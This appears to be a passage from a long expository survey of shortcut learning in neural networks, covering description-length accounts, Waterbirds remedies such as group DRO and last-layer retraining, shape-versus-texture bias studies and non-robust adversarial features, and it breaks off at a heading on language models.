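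The range of dataset sizes at which shape needs the fewest bits depends on the features. If colour wasted 0.5 bits per image, shape would overtake it at 2,250 images. The range can also disappear. Colour and watermarks both need 10,000 bits in total at 33,000 images, so if shape took more than 6,700 bits to state, one of the other two would need fewer bits at every size.

The watermark rule is gerrymandered in much the same way as the long list of emerald descriptions. A preference for short descriptions excludes either one only until the dataset is large enough that the bits it saves in encoding the data outnumber the extra bits needed to state it. Grue never makes up its 20-bit disadvantage, which stays the same however many emeralds we examine before *t*.

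We can apply the formula roughly to Waterbirds. A background rule that is right 95% of the time needs about 0.29 more bits per image than a perfect rule, or about 1,370 bits over the whole training set. A perfect rule about birds would therefore give a shorter total description only if stating it took less than about 1,370 bits more than stating the background rule. Memorising the 240 exceptions would shorten the description by almost nothing, because listing which images they are takes nearly as many bits. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 fitted every exception anyway, which suggests that real networks follow the formula only loosely.

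### Tests with coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested the account on pictures of handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as below 5 or at least 5. Each picture came from one of two environments, or sets of examples that link features to labels differently. In the first, pictures labelled "below 5" were green and the others were red. In the second, the colours were reversed. If 75% of the pictures come from the first environment, a rule based on its colours is right 75% of the time.

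Some pictures also had a watermark, a pattern of 32 pixels along the right edge. Each environment had its own set of patterns. A watermark does not predict the label by itself, but it identifies the environment and therefore how the colour relates to the label. To use the watermark and colour together, a network has to memorise which patterns belong to which environment.

Separate experiments tested the two ends of the window. In the main example for the lower end, colour predicted the label correctly 75% of the time, shape always did, and there were no watermarks. For the upper end, the two environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. Random changes to the labels limited shape to 85% accuracy, while watermark and colour together always predicted the label correctly. Each environment had 50 watermarks.

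They could not calculate the true length of a rule, so they estimated it with a method called prequential coding:

1. Shuffle all the features except one, so that only that feature predicts the label.
2. Train new networks on larger and larger portions of this data, and measure how many bits each network needs for the labels that come next.
3. Subtract the bits that the final network would need for the same labels, and add up the differences.

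For example, if the networks waste 0.5 bits per image on the first 1,000 images, 0.1 on the next 5,000 and none after that, the estimated length is 500 + 500 = 1,000 bits. A feature that networks learn quickly therefore counts as simple. The researchers made similar estimates for partly trained networks, because a network may use a rough version of a digit's shape before it learns the details.

Finally, they trained ordinary networks on different amounts of the unshuffled data. To see which feature each network used, they scrambled one feature at a time in the test pictures and measured how much accuracy fell. As the formula predicted, networks given more data switched from colour to shape in the first setting and from shape to watermarks in the second. The first switch took less data when colour was less reliable, and the second took more data when there were more watermarks. The predicted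 and observed switching points were usually close, with a correlation of 0.976 across all the settings. The main difference was that the formula predicts a sudden switch, while real networks used both features at amounts of data near the switch.

This is a good match, but what it means depends on how length was estimated. The estimate measures how quickly the same type of network learns a feature on its own, so it is closer to availability than to Kolmogorov complexity. Parity, for example, would get a high estimated length despite its short description. The experiment shows that we can predict which feature a network will choose by first measuring how it learns each one separately, but not that networks prefer short programs in general. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers, and no single dataset contained both ends of the window.

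Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps because the network has already learned part of the robust rule. If pretraining reduced the bits needed for the shape rule in the invented example from 1,000 to 300, the learner would switch from colour to shape at 1,000 images instead of 4,500. But pretraining could also reduce the bits needed for a shortcut. They did not test this part of the account.

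### Giving more weight to known groups

Collecting more data may be impossible, and an engineer usually can't tell where the window is. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to change which features the learner chooses by giving it extra information.

Sagawa and colleagues told the learner which of the four groups each training image belonged to. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so the 56 images of waterbirds on land have little influence. Their method, **group DRO** (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the highest of the four groups' average losses. It keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and makes larger updates for images from those groups.

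This works badly if the network can memorise the training images. Once every image has almost no loss, all four groups do equally well, and the algorithm has no basis for favouring any of them. Sagawa and colleagues therefore limited memorisation, either with very strong weight decay or by stopping after one pass through the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new Waterbirds images.

| Length or type of training | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
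|---|---|---|
| Until the network fits every image | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| With strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Limiting memorisation made ordinary training much worse, because a network that can't fit every image fails on the rare groups first. With group DRO, the same limits helped. Adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant, then raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. The added term gives extra weight to small groups, which are harder to generalise from.

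A simpler method trains the network on images from each group equally often. After a wider search for good settings, it reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ordinary training.

The disadvantage is that somebody has to suspect the background and label it in every training image. But the groups needn't be exactly right. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, and gender was the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues defined the groups by whether the person wore lipstick, instead of by gender, and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the groups were based on gender and 37.8% for ordinary training. Someone still had to choose an attribute closely related to the real shortcut.

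### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise birds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by pasting the test birds onto a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy for networks they fine-tuned on data with different shares of birds on the matching background.

| Training birds on the matching background | Normal test backgrounds | Grey backgrounds |
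|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained on data with no exceptions, yet it recognised birds on grey almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. It had features for recognising birds but gave more weight to the background.

Pretraining on ImageNet may have supplied those features, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from random weights on joined images like those of Shah and colleagues. When a digit in the top half always gave the right answer, the networks ignored the bottom half and scored 0% on the worst group. The researchers then trained a simple linear classifier on the output of the network's last convolutional layer. It identified the bottom half accurately when that was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a vehicle. When the top digit was right only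 95% or 99% of the time, the classifier did nearly as well as possible even with vehicles. Gradient starvation can therefore stop a network from using the core feature without removing that feature from the network.

This suggests a remedy that takes little compute, called deep feature reweighting. Engineers train a network normally, replace its last layer, and train only the new layer on a small dataset with equal numbers from each group. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The method needs group labels only for the small dataset, so it is much easier to use than group DRO when labels are expensive.

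*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that the last layer isn't the only source of error. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained pairs of networks side by side, one on birds with random backgrounds and one on birds that nearly always had matching backgrounds. By training some layers on one kind of data and the rest on the other, they could measure how much each part of the network contributed to the errors. With ResNet-18, the test error was 2.1% after training with random backgrounds and 18.2% after training with matching ones.

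When only the last layer learned from random backgrounds, about a third of these extra errors remained, and the share ranged from about a fifth to a third across the four architectures Tsoy and Konstantinov tested. But there were almost no extra errors when only the last layer learned from matching backgrounds. The last layer hardly used the background unless the layers below had made it easy to use. They conclude that earlier layers mostly encode the spurious feature and later ones mostly lose the core feature.

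*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reached a similar conclusion with medical data. Retraining the last layer could improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, but the networks remained susceptible to spurious features. Overall, the evidence suggests that networks often learn more about the core feature than their answers show, but less than they would without the shortcut.

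### Rules that hold in every environment

Both of these remedies require someone to identify the shortcut. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposes a method that needs only training data from several environments. It looks for features for which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment.

The paper introduced an earlier version of the coloured digits to test this. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which uses the same data, gives the exact settings. Random changes to the labels mean that shape is right 75% of the time everywhere, while the reliability of colour varies:

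| Environment | Shape is right | Colour is right |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 75% | 80% |
| Second training environment | 75% | 90% |
| Test environment | 75% | 10% |

A classifier that uses colour should be 80% confident in the first environment and 90% confident in the second. No single colour classifier is best in both, so colour fails the test. Shape passes because a classifier that uses it should be 75% confident in both environments. The best rule that passes the test would be right 75% of the time in training and in testing.

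Colour is the more predictive feature in both training environments, so any learner that maximises training accuracy has to use it, as with the surgical ink. The method therefore has to accept a worse fit to the training data. The network trained this way did worse than an ordinary one in training, but it relied less on colour and did better in the test environment.

Later work found that the method is unreliable. Its exact form is hard to compute, so researchers use approximations. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives simple examples with two-bit inputs in which one approximation learns a worse rule than ordinary training does. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) adapted the method to another set of coloured digits and tried two ways of dividing them into environments. Neither did better than ordinary training, but converting the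 pictures to grey worked perfectly. If people already know that colour is the shortcut, they may be better off removing it.

The training environments also have to differ in how reliably colour predicts the label. If colour were right 85% of the time in both, it would look as stable as shape, and the method would not reject it.

### When imbalance helps

Group weighting and last-layer retraining both try to stop the most common groups from dominating. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found a case where balanced data gave the worst results. They trained small transformers to decide whether the sum of five whole numbers, each from 0 to 19, was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even.

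A training run counted as successful if, at any of the regular checks, the network was right on all 2,048 test examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer. The smaller network had one layer with one attention head, the component that draws information from other positions. The larger had two layers with two heads each.

| Training examples where the shortcut is right | Successful runs, smaller network | Successful runs, larger network |
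|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 70% | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90% | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

In the larger network, accuracy on the exceptions first fell towards zero as the network learned the shortcut, then rose in the successful runs. Chou and Hoang explain this by **shortcut saturation**. As in gradient starvation, examples that fit the shortcut produce smaller gradients as the network becomes more confident, but each exception still produces a large one. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time, an exception's gradient should be about nine times as large as that of an example that fits. The measured ratio was about 9 in the smaller network and 17 in the larger one. Chou and Hoang think these large gradients push a network with enough capacity to reorganise around the true rule.

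That explanation seems incomplete, because the shortcut also weakens the average gradient for learning the true rule, which should make the rule harder to learn. The shortcut may also teach the network a useful intermediate step. To use the shortcut, the network has to learn which numbers are odd, and it needs the same information to work out whether the sum is odd. With balanced data, knowing whether one number is odd doesn't help to predict the label, so nothing rewards the network for learning this step. Chou and Hoang did not test this possibility, and they describe their evidence as correlational. The larger network did succeed with balanced data when the numbers ranged only from 0 to 10, so the benefit of imbalance probably depends on how hard the true rule is to find.

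With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 runs of the larger network succeeded at the 90% setting, but 15 of those later went back to relying on the shortcut. On all four main tasks, two-layer networks succeeded least often, or tied for least often, when the shortcut carried no information. A second layer helped less consistently. On one task that used remainders after division by three, a one-layer network did better than any two-layer network.

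Balancing photographs of birds can still help despite these results. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment, balancing the backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 91.9%. Chou and Hoang did not test group DRO or last-layer retraining.

### Shifts that nobody anticipated

Worst-group accuracy, like the test with stars and moons, can reveal only failures that its designers thought of. If most waterbirds in the original photographs were flying and most landbirds were perched, a network that classified birds by posture could do well in all four groups and on grey backgrounds but still fail on a perched gull.

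The remedies have the same limitation. Group DRO protects only the groups it is given, last-layer retraining needs a dataset in which the shortcut no longer works, and the invariance method needs environments in which the shortcut's reliability changes. Sagawa and colleagues note that groups chosen in advance can capture many known problems, such as differences between patients in medical data, but they leave other kinds of shift to future work.

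Success on one benchmark is also a poor guide to success on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared the worst-group accuracy of different methods across several datasets. Results on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with results on CelebA, and were negatively correlated with results on NICO++, another image dataset, so methods that did better on Waterbirds tended to do worse on NICO++. The method with the best Waterbirds score therefore may not be the best choice for a new problem.

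Waterbirds results are even harder to interpret when the models never trained on the dataset. *SpurLens* (2025) asked several models that process both pictures and text whether each image contained a waterbird. All of them showed substantial performance gaps, which the paper attributed to spurious features. But the pasted pictures look artificial, which could itself cause errors. Any reliance on backgrounds must also have come from the models' earlier training data, where nobody had fixed the share of birds on matching backgrounds at 95%.

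## Photographs, and whether networks use texture, shape or patterns people cannot see

Researchers who paste birds onto backgrounds choose which two features compete, but an ordinary photograph of a cat contains many features that could identify the animal, including its outline, its fur and perhaps patterns too faint for people to notice. Researchers have to test indirectly which of these a network uses, and they still disagree about how to interpret the results.

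### A cat with an elephant's skin

A common explanation of how convolutional networks recognise objects was that early layers detect edges, later layers combine edges into parts such as wheels, and the last layers recognise whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this against a rival explanation, that networks mostly recognise surface textures such as fur.

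The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, from 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. People and four standard networks recognised almost all of them, and almost all of 48 pictures that showed only a texture, such as elephant skin. When the researchers reduced the objects to black silhouettes or bare edges, the networks did much worse than people. But the networks had trained on photographs, so they might have failed because such images were unfamiliar, not because they did not use shape.

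The researchers therefore needed pictures that looked more like photographs but whose shape and texture belonged to different categories. They made them with **style transfer**, which adjusts an image's pixels until a network's detailed responses to it match those for one picture, such as a cat, and the overall statistics of its responses match those for another, such as elephant skin. The result has a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. People saw each of 1,280 such images for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer.

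The **shape bias** is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Most of the four networks classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

### Training on restyled photographs

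One possible reason is that ImageNet can be solved largely without shape. Networks called BagNets can use only the contents of small patches of a picture, not how the patches fit together. Even with patches of 9 × 9 pixels, a BagNet's five best guesses from 1,000 labels included the correct one for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs.

To make texture useless for predicting the label, Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, which mostly preserved the outlines. The table shows how often the correct label was among a network's five best guesses.

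| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet-50 | BagNet, 9-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Photographs | 92.9% | 70.0% |
| Photographs | Restyled pictures | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| Restyled pictures | Restyled pictures | 79.0% | 10.0% |
| Restyled pictures | Photographs | 82.6% | 10.9% |

The collapse in the BagNet's accuracy suggests that the restyling removed most of the useful local texture. ResNet-50 could still learn the task from restyled pictures, and what it learned also worked on photographs. Training on photographs helped little with restyled pictures. Training on restyled pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% with no change to the architecture. It also improved accuracy under almost every kind of image distortion, except blurring.

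So the architecture does not force a network to use texture. The original preference for texture may not have been an inductive bias either. If texture predicts ImageNet labels better than shape does, any learner that maximises accuracy will use it, just as it would use the surgical ink in the skin cancer pictures.

### Cropping, blurring and other changes to the data

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) looked for the source of the preference for texture. They first tested whether shape is harder for convolutional networks to learn. In one dataset, many small copies of one letter form a large copy of another, so the small letter counts as the texture and the large one as the shape. Both come from the same alphabet, which makes the comparison unusually fair. ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older convolutional network,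 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and time to learn the large letter than the small one.

That result pointed to the training data. Engineers usually alter pictures at random before showing them to a network, a practice called **data augmentation**. The standard procedure cuts out a random piece of the picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A small piece of a cat picture often shows fur but not the cat's outline. When Hermann and colleagues used the centre of each picture instead of a random piece, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

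They then added other changes one by one, so each row of the table includes all the changes above it. The answers are percentages of all the cue-conflict images.

| Change to training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
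| Random noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes to more of the pictures | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Training three times as long | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Changes to the architecture had smaller effects. Replacing every convolutional layer with attention, the mechanism used in transformers, gave a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for a matching convolutional network. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%.

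The training objective mattered somewhat more, though part of its effect came from augmentation. SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar outputs for differently altered versions of a picture, reached 37.0%, but ordinary training with labels reached 40.4% with the same alterations.

The last column of the table suggests that texture is sometimes useful. As shape bias rose to 62.2%, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 5.5 percentage points. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog with similar bodies and different coats, and a network that neglects coats will confuse them. But networks trained for shape did better on drawings and restyled pictures, so whether that training is worthwhile depends on where people will use the network.

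Texture-biased networks also contain a lot of information about shape. When Hermann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, it identified the shape in 77.9% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 65.6%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Some of what a network has learned about shape does not affect its answer, as with the networks that could recognise birds but classified images by background.

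### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that style transfer covers the whole picture, so the elephant skin fills the background as well as the cat and gives the network much more evidence for "elephant". The transferred texture also includes colours and pieces of outline. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

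Their own test has no conflicting cues. They took 800 photographs from the same 16 categories and weakened one kind of information at a time:

- To disrupt the overall outline, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt smaller shapes, such as an ear or a handle, they shuffled a 6 × 6 grid.
- To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges.
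- To remove colour, they converted the picture to grey.

Twenty people took the same test and chose from written category names. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Outline disrupted | Smaller shapes disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
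| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |

ResNet-50 with basic training kept about 80% of its accuracy on images with little texture, but only 28% on images whose smaller shapes were broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Modern training methods reduced this reliance in ResNet-50 but not in every network design, so architecture may still have some effect.

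A simple scoring rule shows how both sets of results can be right. Suppose a network gives a category 2 points if the shape matches and 3 points if the texture matches, then picks the category with the most points. A cat with elephant skin gets 2 points for "cat" and 3 for "elephant", so the network always answers "elephant" and has a shape bias of zero. If we smooth away the fur of an ordinary cat, "cat" still gets 2 points and every other category gets none, so the network loses no accuracy. The conflict test measures which cue determines the answer when the cues disagree, while the suppression test measures how much the network depends on each cue when nothing contradicts it. The suppression test is usually more relevant for a network that will be used on ordinary photographs, but the conflict test is a better guide to what happens when a misleading cue appears.

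The suppression test doesn't weaken the cues equally. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The table may therefore understate how much texture matters. Shuffling also creates new edges where the pieces meet, which could cause a network to make errors.

Even so, ResNet-50's low score after shuffling is hard to reconcile with the idea that it uses only texture. The pieces in the 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide. A BagNet that uses patches 33 pixels wide and ignores their arrangement has a top-five accuracy of 86.4% on ImageNet photographs, so a network that worked this way should still score fairly well after the shuffle.

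Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 from random weights on other kinds of image. Networks trained on medical images usually depended more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture. The architecture was the same throughout, so these differences must come largely from the data.

### Problems with the shape score

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often can't identify the textures in the original conflict images either. Agreement between people was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

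They also object to reporting a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that recognises 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. A rising shape bias can therefore mean only that a network has become worse at textures. (In Hermann and colleagues' experiment, shape answers really did become more common, from 11.7% to 38.3%.)

Kim and colleagues made new images that show one clear cue at a time, and let networks answer with any of ImageNet's labels. A network scores 1 point if the correct label is its first choice, half a point if it is the second, a third of a point if it is the third, and so on. On this test, texture made up 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score for shape and texture, compared with 0.77 on the older images. This near-even split doesn't establish that the network has no preference, because the balance depends on the test's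 categories. Kim and colleagues chose ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. A different selection could shift the result either way.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested this more directly. Removing the conflicting texture from the background, while leaving it on the object, raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on restyled pictures had. Some of the jump from 22% to 81% may therefore come from the network learning to ignore background texture rather than getting better at recognising shapes.

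Together, these tests support a narrower claim than the original. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 tends to follow texture when texture fills the picture and conflicts with the shape, but on normal photographs it also depends heavily on small-scale shape.

### Newer vision models

Models trained on both pictures and text tend to be closer to people in the features they use. In Burgert and colleagues' test, the closest match was a vision transformer trained with CLIP, which teaches a model to match pictures with their captions. It kept 75.8% of its accuracy when the smaller shapes were disrupted, compared with 76.3% for people. Kim and colleagues found that several CLIP-style models preferred shape, as did several versions of DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that language guidance during training moves a vision network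 from texture towards shape.

Other factors besides text can also lead models to use shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that models trained to generate images tend to rely on shape, though the balance varies a lot between kinds of object. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) attributes a similar shift to training images that imitate how human vision develops, which fits Hermann and colleagues' emphasis on data.

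In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the original conflict images to a range of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. When the models had to choose from a list of categories, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, well above ResNet-50 and well below people. Changing only the prompt moved the shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72% without much effect on accuracy. The part of the model that processes the picture passes on information about both shape and texture, and the instructions influence which one determines the answer, so it makes little sense to speak of a single fixed preference in such a model.

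Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and some of their successors still recognise outlines poorly. *BareBones* (2026) tested how well models could name species from full-colour pictures and from silhouettes.

| Model | Full colour | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.0% | 49.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.2% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 53.1% |

Newer models have since replaced all three. *BareBones* attributes the drops to a dependence on texture, but a silhouette also removes colour and every edge inside the outline. Some species are nearly impossible to tell apart by outline alone, and in a separate part of the benchmark, no model recognised any silhouette from 137 of 200 bird species. The large differences between models are better evidence than the drops themselves, since Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 55 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 12 on the same pictures.

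### Changes too small to see

Besides shape and texture, which people can see and name, networks can use features that have no name. The evidence comes from **adversarial examples**, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. In a well-known case, researchers changed a photograph of a panda so little that nobody could see the difference, and a network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

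Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such errors occur because the alterations change real features of the data, which predict the label but can be reversed by a tiny change. Many researchers had thought the errors were flaws in the network, caused by chance quirks of the training examples.

An invented example shows how a feature can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose that pictures have 10,000 pixels, and that the brightness of each pixel varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Each pixel's average brightness is 0.02 above the overall mean in pictures of cats and 0.02 below it in pictures of dogs. Guessing from one pixel would be right only 50.8% of the time. But if the pixels vary independently, the average over all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, and a rule that uses this average is right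 about 98% of the time. Darkening every pixel of a cat picture by 0.04 is a tiny change compared with the normal variation, but it makes the rule classify the picture as a dog about 98% of the time.

Ilyas and colleagues define this exactly for two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1. A feature f(x), scaled to average zero, is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y × f(x) > 0.

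It is robustly useful if this remains true after an opponent makes the most damaging small change δ to each input:

average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) > 0.

A **non-robust feature** meets the first condition but not the second. In the invented example, average brightness is non-robust if the opponent may change each pixel by 0.04. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

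### Learning from labels that look wrong

To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures whose labels looked wrong to people. With CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs in ten classes, they proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on the photographs.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a new class. In one version of the experiment they picked it at random. In another they always used the next class on the list, so that every cat became a deer.
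3. They adjusted the pixels in 100 small steps until the network classified the photograph as the new class. The total change was so small that, spread evenly, it would alter each colour value by about 2 levels out of 255.
4. They gave the altered photograph the new label. People looking at it would see a cat with the label "deer".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels alone.
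6. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

They repeated the experiment with larger photographs from ImageNet, sorted into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary test photographs.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
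| Altered photographs, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

To a person, the random version looks just like Zhang and colleagues' experiment with random labels. The network trained in that experiment did no better than guessing on new pictures, but the new network got 63.3% right. So the faint alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in untouched photographs of the same class.

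The version with the next class on the list is a harder test. Every training picture that looked like a cat had the label "deer", so the visible features predicted the labels perfectly. A network that learned only this rule would label real cats as deer and get almost every test photograph wrong. The new network still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned the faint patterns even though it could have relied on the visible ones. We would expect the lower score if it also learned something from the visible animals.

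Ilyas and colleagues ran a complementary experiment that removed non-robust features. They started with a network that adversarial training had made hard to fool. For each photograph, they adjusted an unrelated picture until this network's internal responses to it matched its responses to the photograph. The new pictures contained mainly features that this network used. Ordinary training on them gave 85.4% accuracy on normal test photographs, and 48.2% when an opponent could make very small changes to the test photographs. With the same changes allowed, accuracy was only 4.5% after ordinary training on the original photographs and 82.5% after full adversarial training. The fragility therefore comes partly from the data and not only from the training method.

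Learners therefore do not favour features that people recognise by default. The rule that the new network learned would look highly gerrymandered to a person, since it groups pictures with no visible property in common. But unlike the long lists of exceptions that a simplicity bias excludes, it works on photographs that the network has never seen.

### Objections to calling them features

Some of the accuracy in the random version could have come from visible features, because the alterations might have shifted the visible content slightly towards the new class. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage in a published reply and found that it could account for a small part of the accuracy. Leakage can't explain the accuracy in the version where each class became the next on the list, because the visible features there pointed to the wrong answer.

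Another reply, by Preetum Nakkiran, showed that some adversarial examples are bugs. He constructed alterations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and a new network trained on the altered images learned nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, since they claim only that non-robust features cause much of the problem. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the same distinction and uses "adversarial bugs" for the blind spots of a particular set of weights.

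Ilyas and colleagues called a feature useful if it helped a network trained to predict labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a useful feature should also help under other ways of learning, and concludes that non-robust features are not real by this standard. The stricter standard is reasonable if "real" means useful for many purposes. The original result, that the patterns help to predict the labels of new photographs, still stands.

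That result is limited because the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs. If the way people took, selected or compressed the pictures left faint traces that differ between cats and deer, a network could use those traces and pass the test. The experiment rules out chance patterns in the training set, but it can't show whether the network learned a property of cats or a property of one collection's pictures of cats.

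### Signal, noise and artefacts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that these results reopen Goodman's question of which predicates we should project. Non-robust features support successful predictions, but people can't perceive them, so they play no part in the inherited sense of similarity that Quine appealed to. Quine's reason for trusting the properties we notice doesn't justify rejecting the others, and he expected mature sciences to outgrow the innate sense of similarity.

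Non-robust features differ from grue in that they have already worked on photographs that were not used in training, whereas grue cannot be tested in this way until *t*. They fail when someone deliberately alters the pixels, so they are more like the grass behind a cow, although people can see the grass.

Buckner thinks the debate has focused too narrowly on a choice between signal and noise, and he adds a third possibility, the **artefact**. An artefact carries useful information but arises partly from the way someone records or processes the data. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, reveals where the light source is, but its form depends on the camera's lens as much as on the light. Buckner also gives the example of the overshoot that appears next to a sudden jump in a signal when the signal is approximated by adding up smooth waves. The overshoot shows very accurately where the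 jump is but is misleading about the signal's height there.

Non-robust features could be artefacts of this kind, but our inability to see them isn't enough to show that they are. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Those contrasts are real, and a biologist who ignored them might not understand why a mating display works. Buckner also notes that whether something counts as an artefact depends on the purpose. For example, lens flares are part of the picture when a film director adds them deliberately, as some may do.

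Among other ways to make progress, he suggests that researchers could classify non-robust features by how they arise. Goh had already described two kinds. One is an ensemble, in which many weak signals combine into a useful one, much like the 10,000 pixels in the invented example. The other is a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. Such a mixture contains no new information, and science could do without it. Ilyas and colleagues argue that mixtures can't explain their results, because a network that learned from the useless part would not have generalised.

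Buckner also recommends checking whether people can use a feature to bring about changes in the world. This works well for a pattern in a protein that might help to design a drug, but it is less helpful for photographs, because editing a picture of a cat doesn't change the cat, whether the edit alters a faint pattern or paints over the ears.

His other suggestion is triangulation, which means asking the same question with several different methods and trusting the answers on which they agree. Ilyas and colleagues did some of this when they trained five architectures on altered photographs made with a single ResNet-50. Adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these photographs, which suggests that different networks use similar patterns. However, they tested only five architectures, all trained on the same collection. A stronger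 check would be to train a network on the altered photographs and test it on pictures of the same animals from a different source.

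## Sentences, and preferences acquired from earlier training

Experiments on language can test whether a learner acquires a preference from earlier data, because most language models go through broad pretraining before they learn a particular task, and researchers can write sentences that satisfy one rule and break another.

### Shared words instead of grammar

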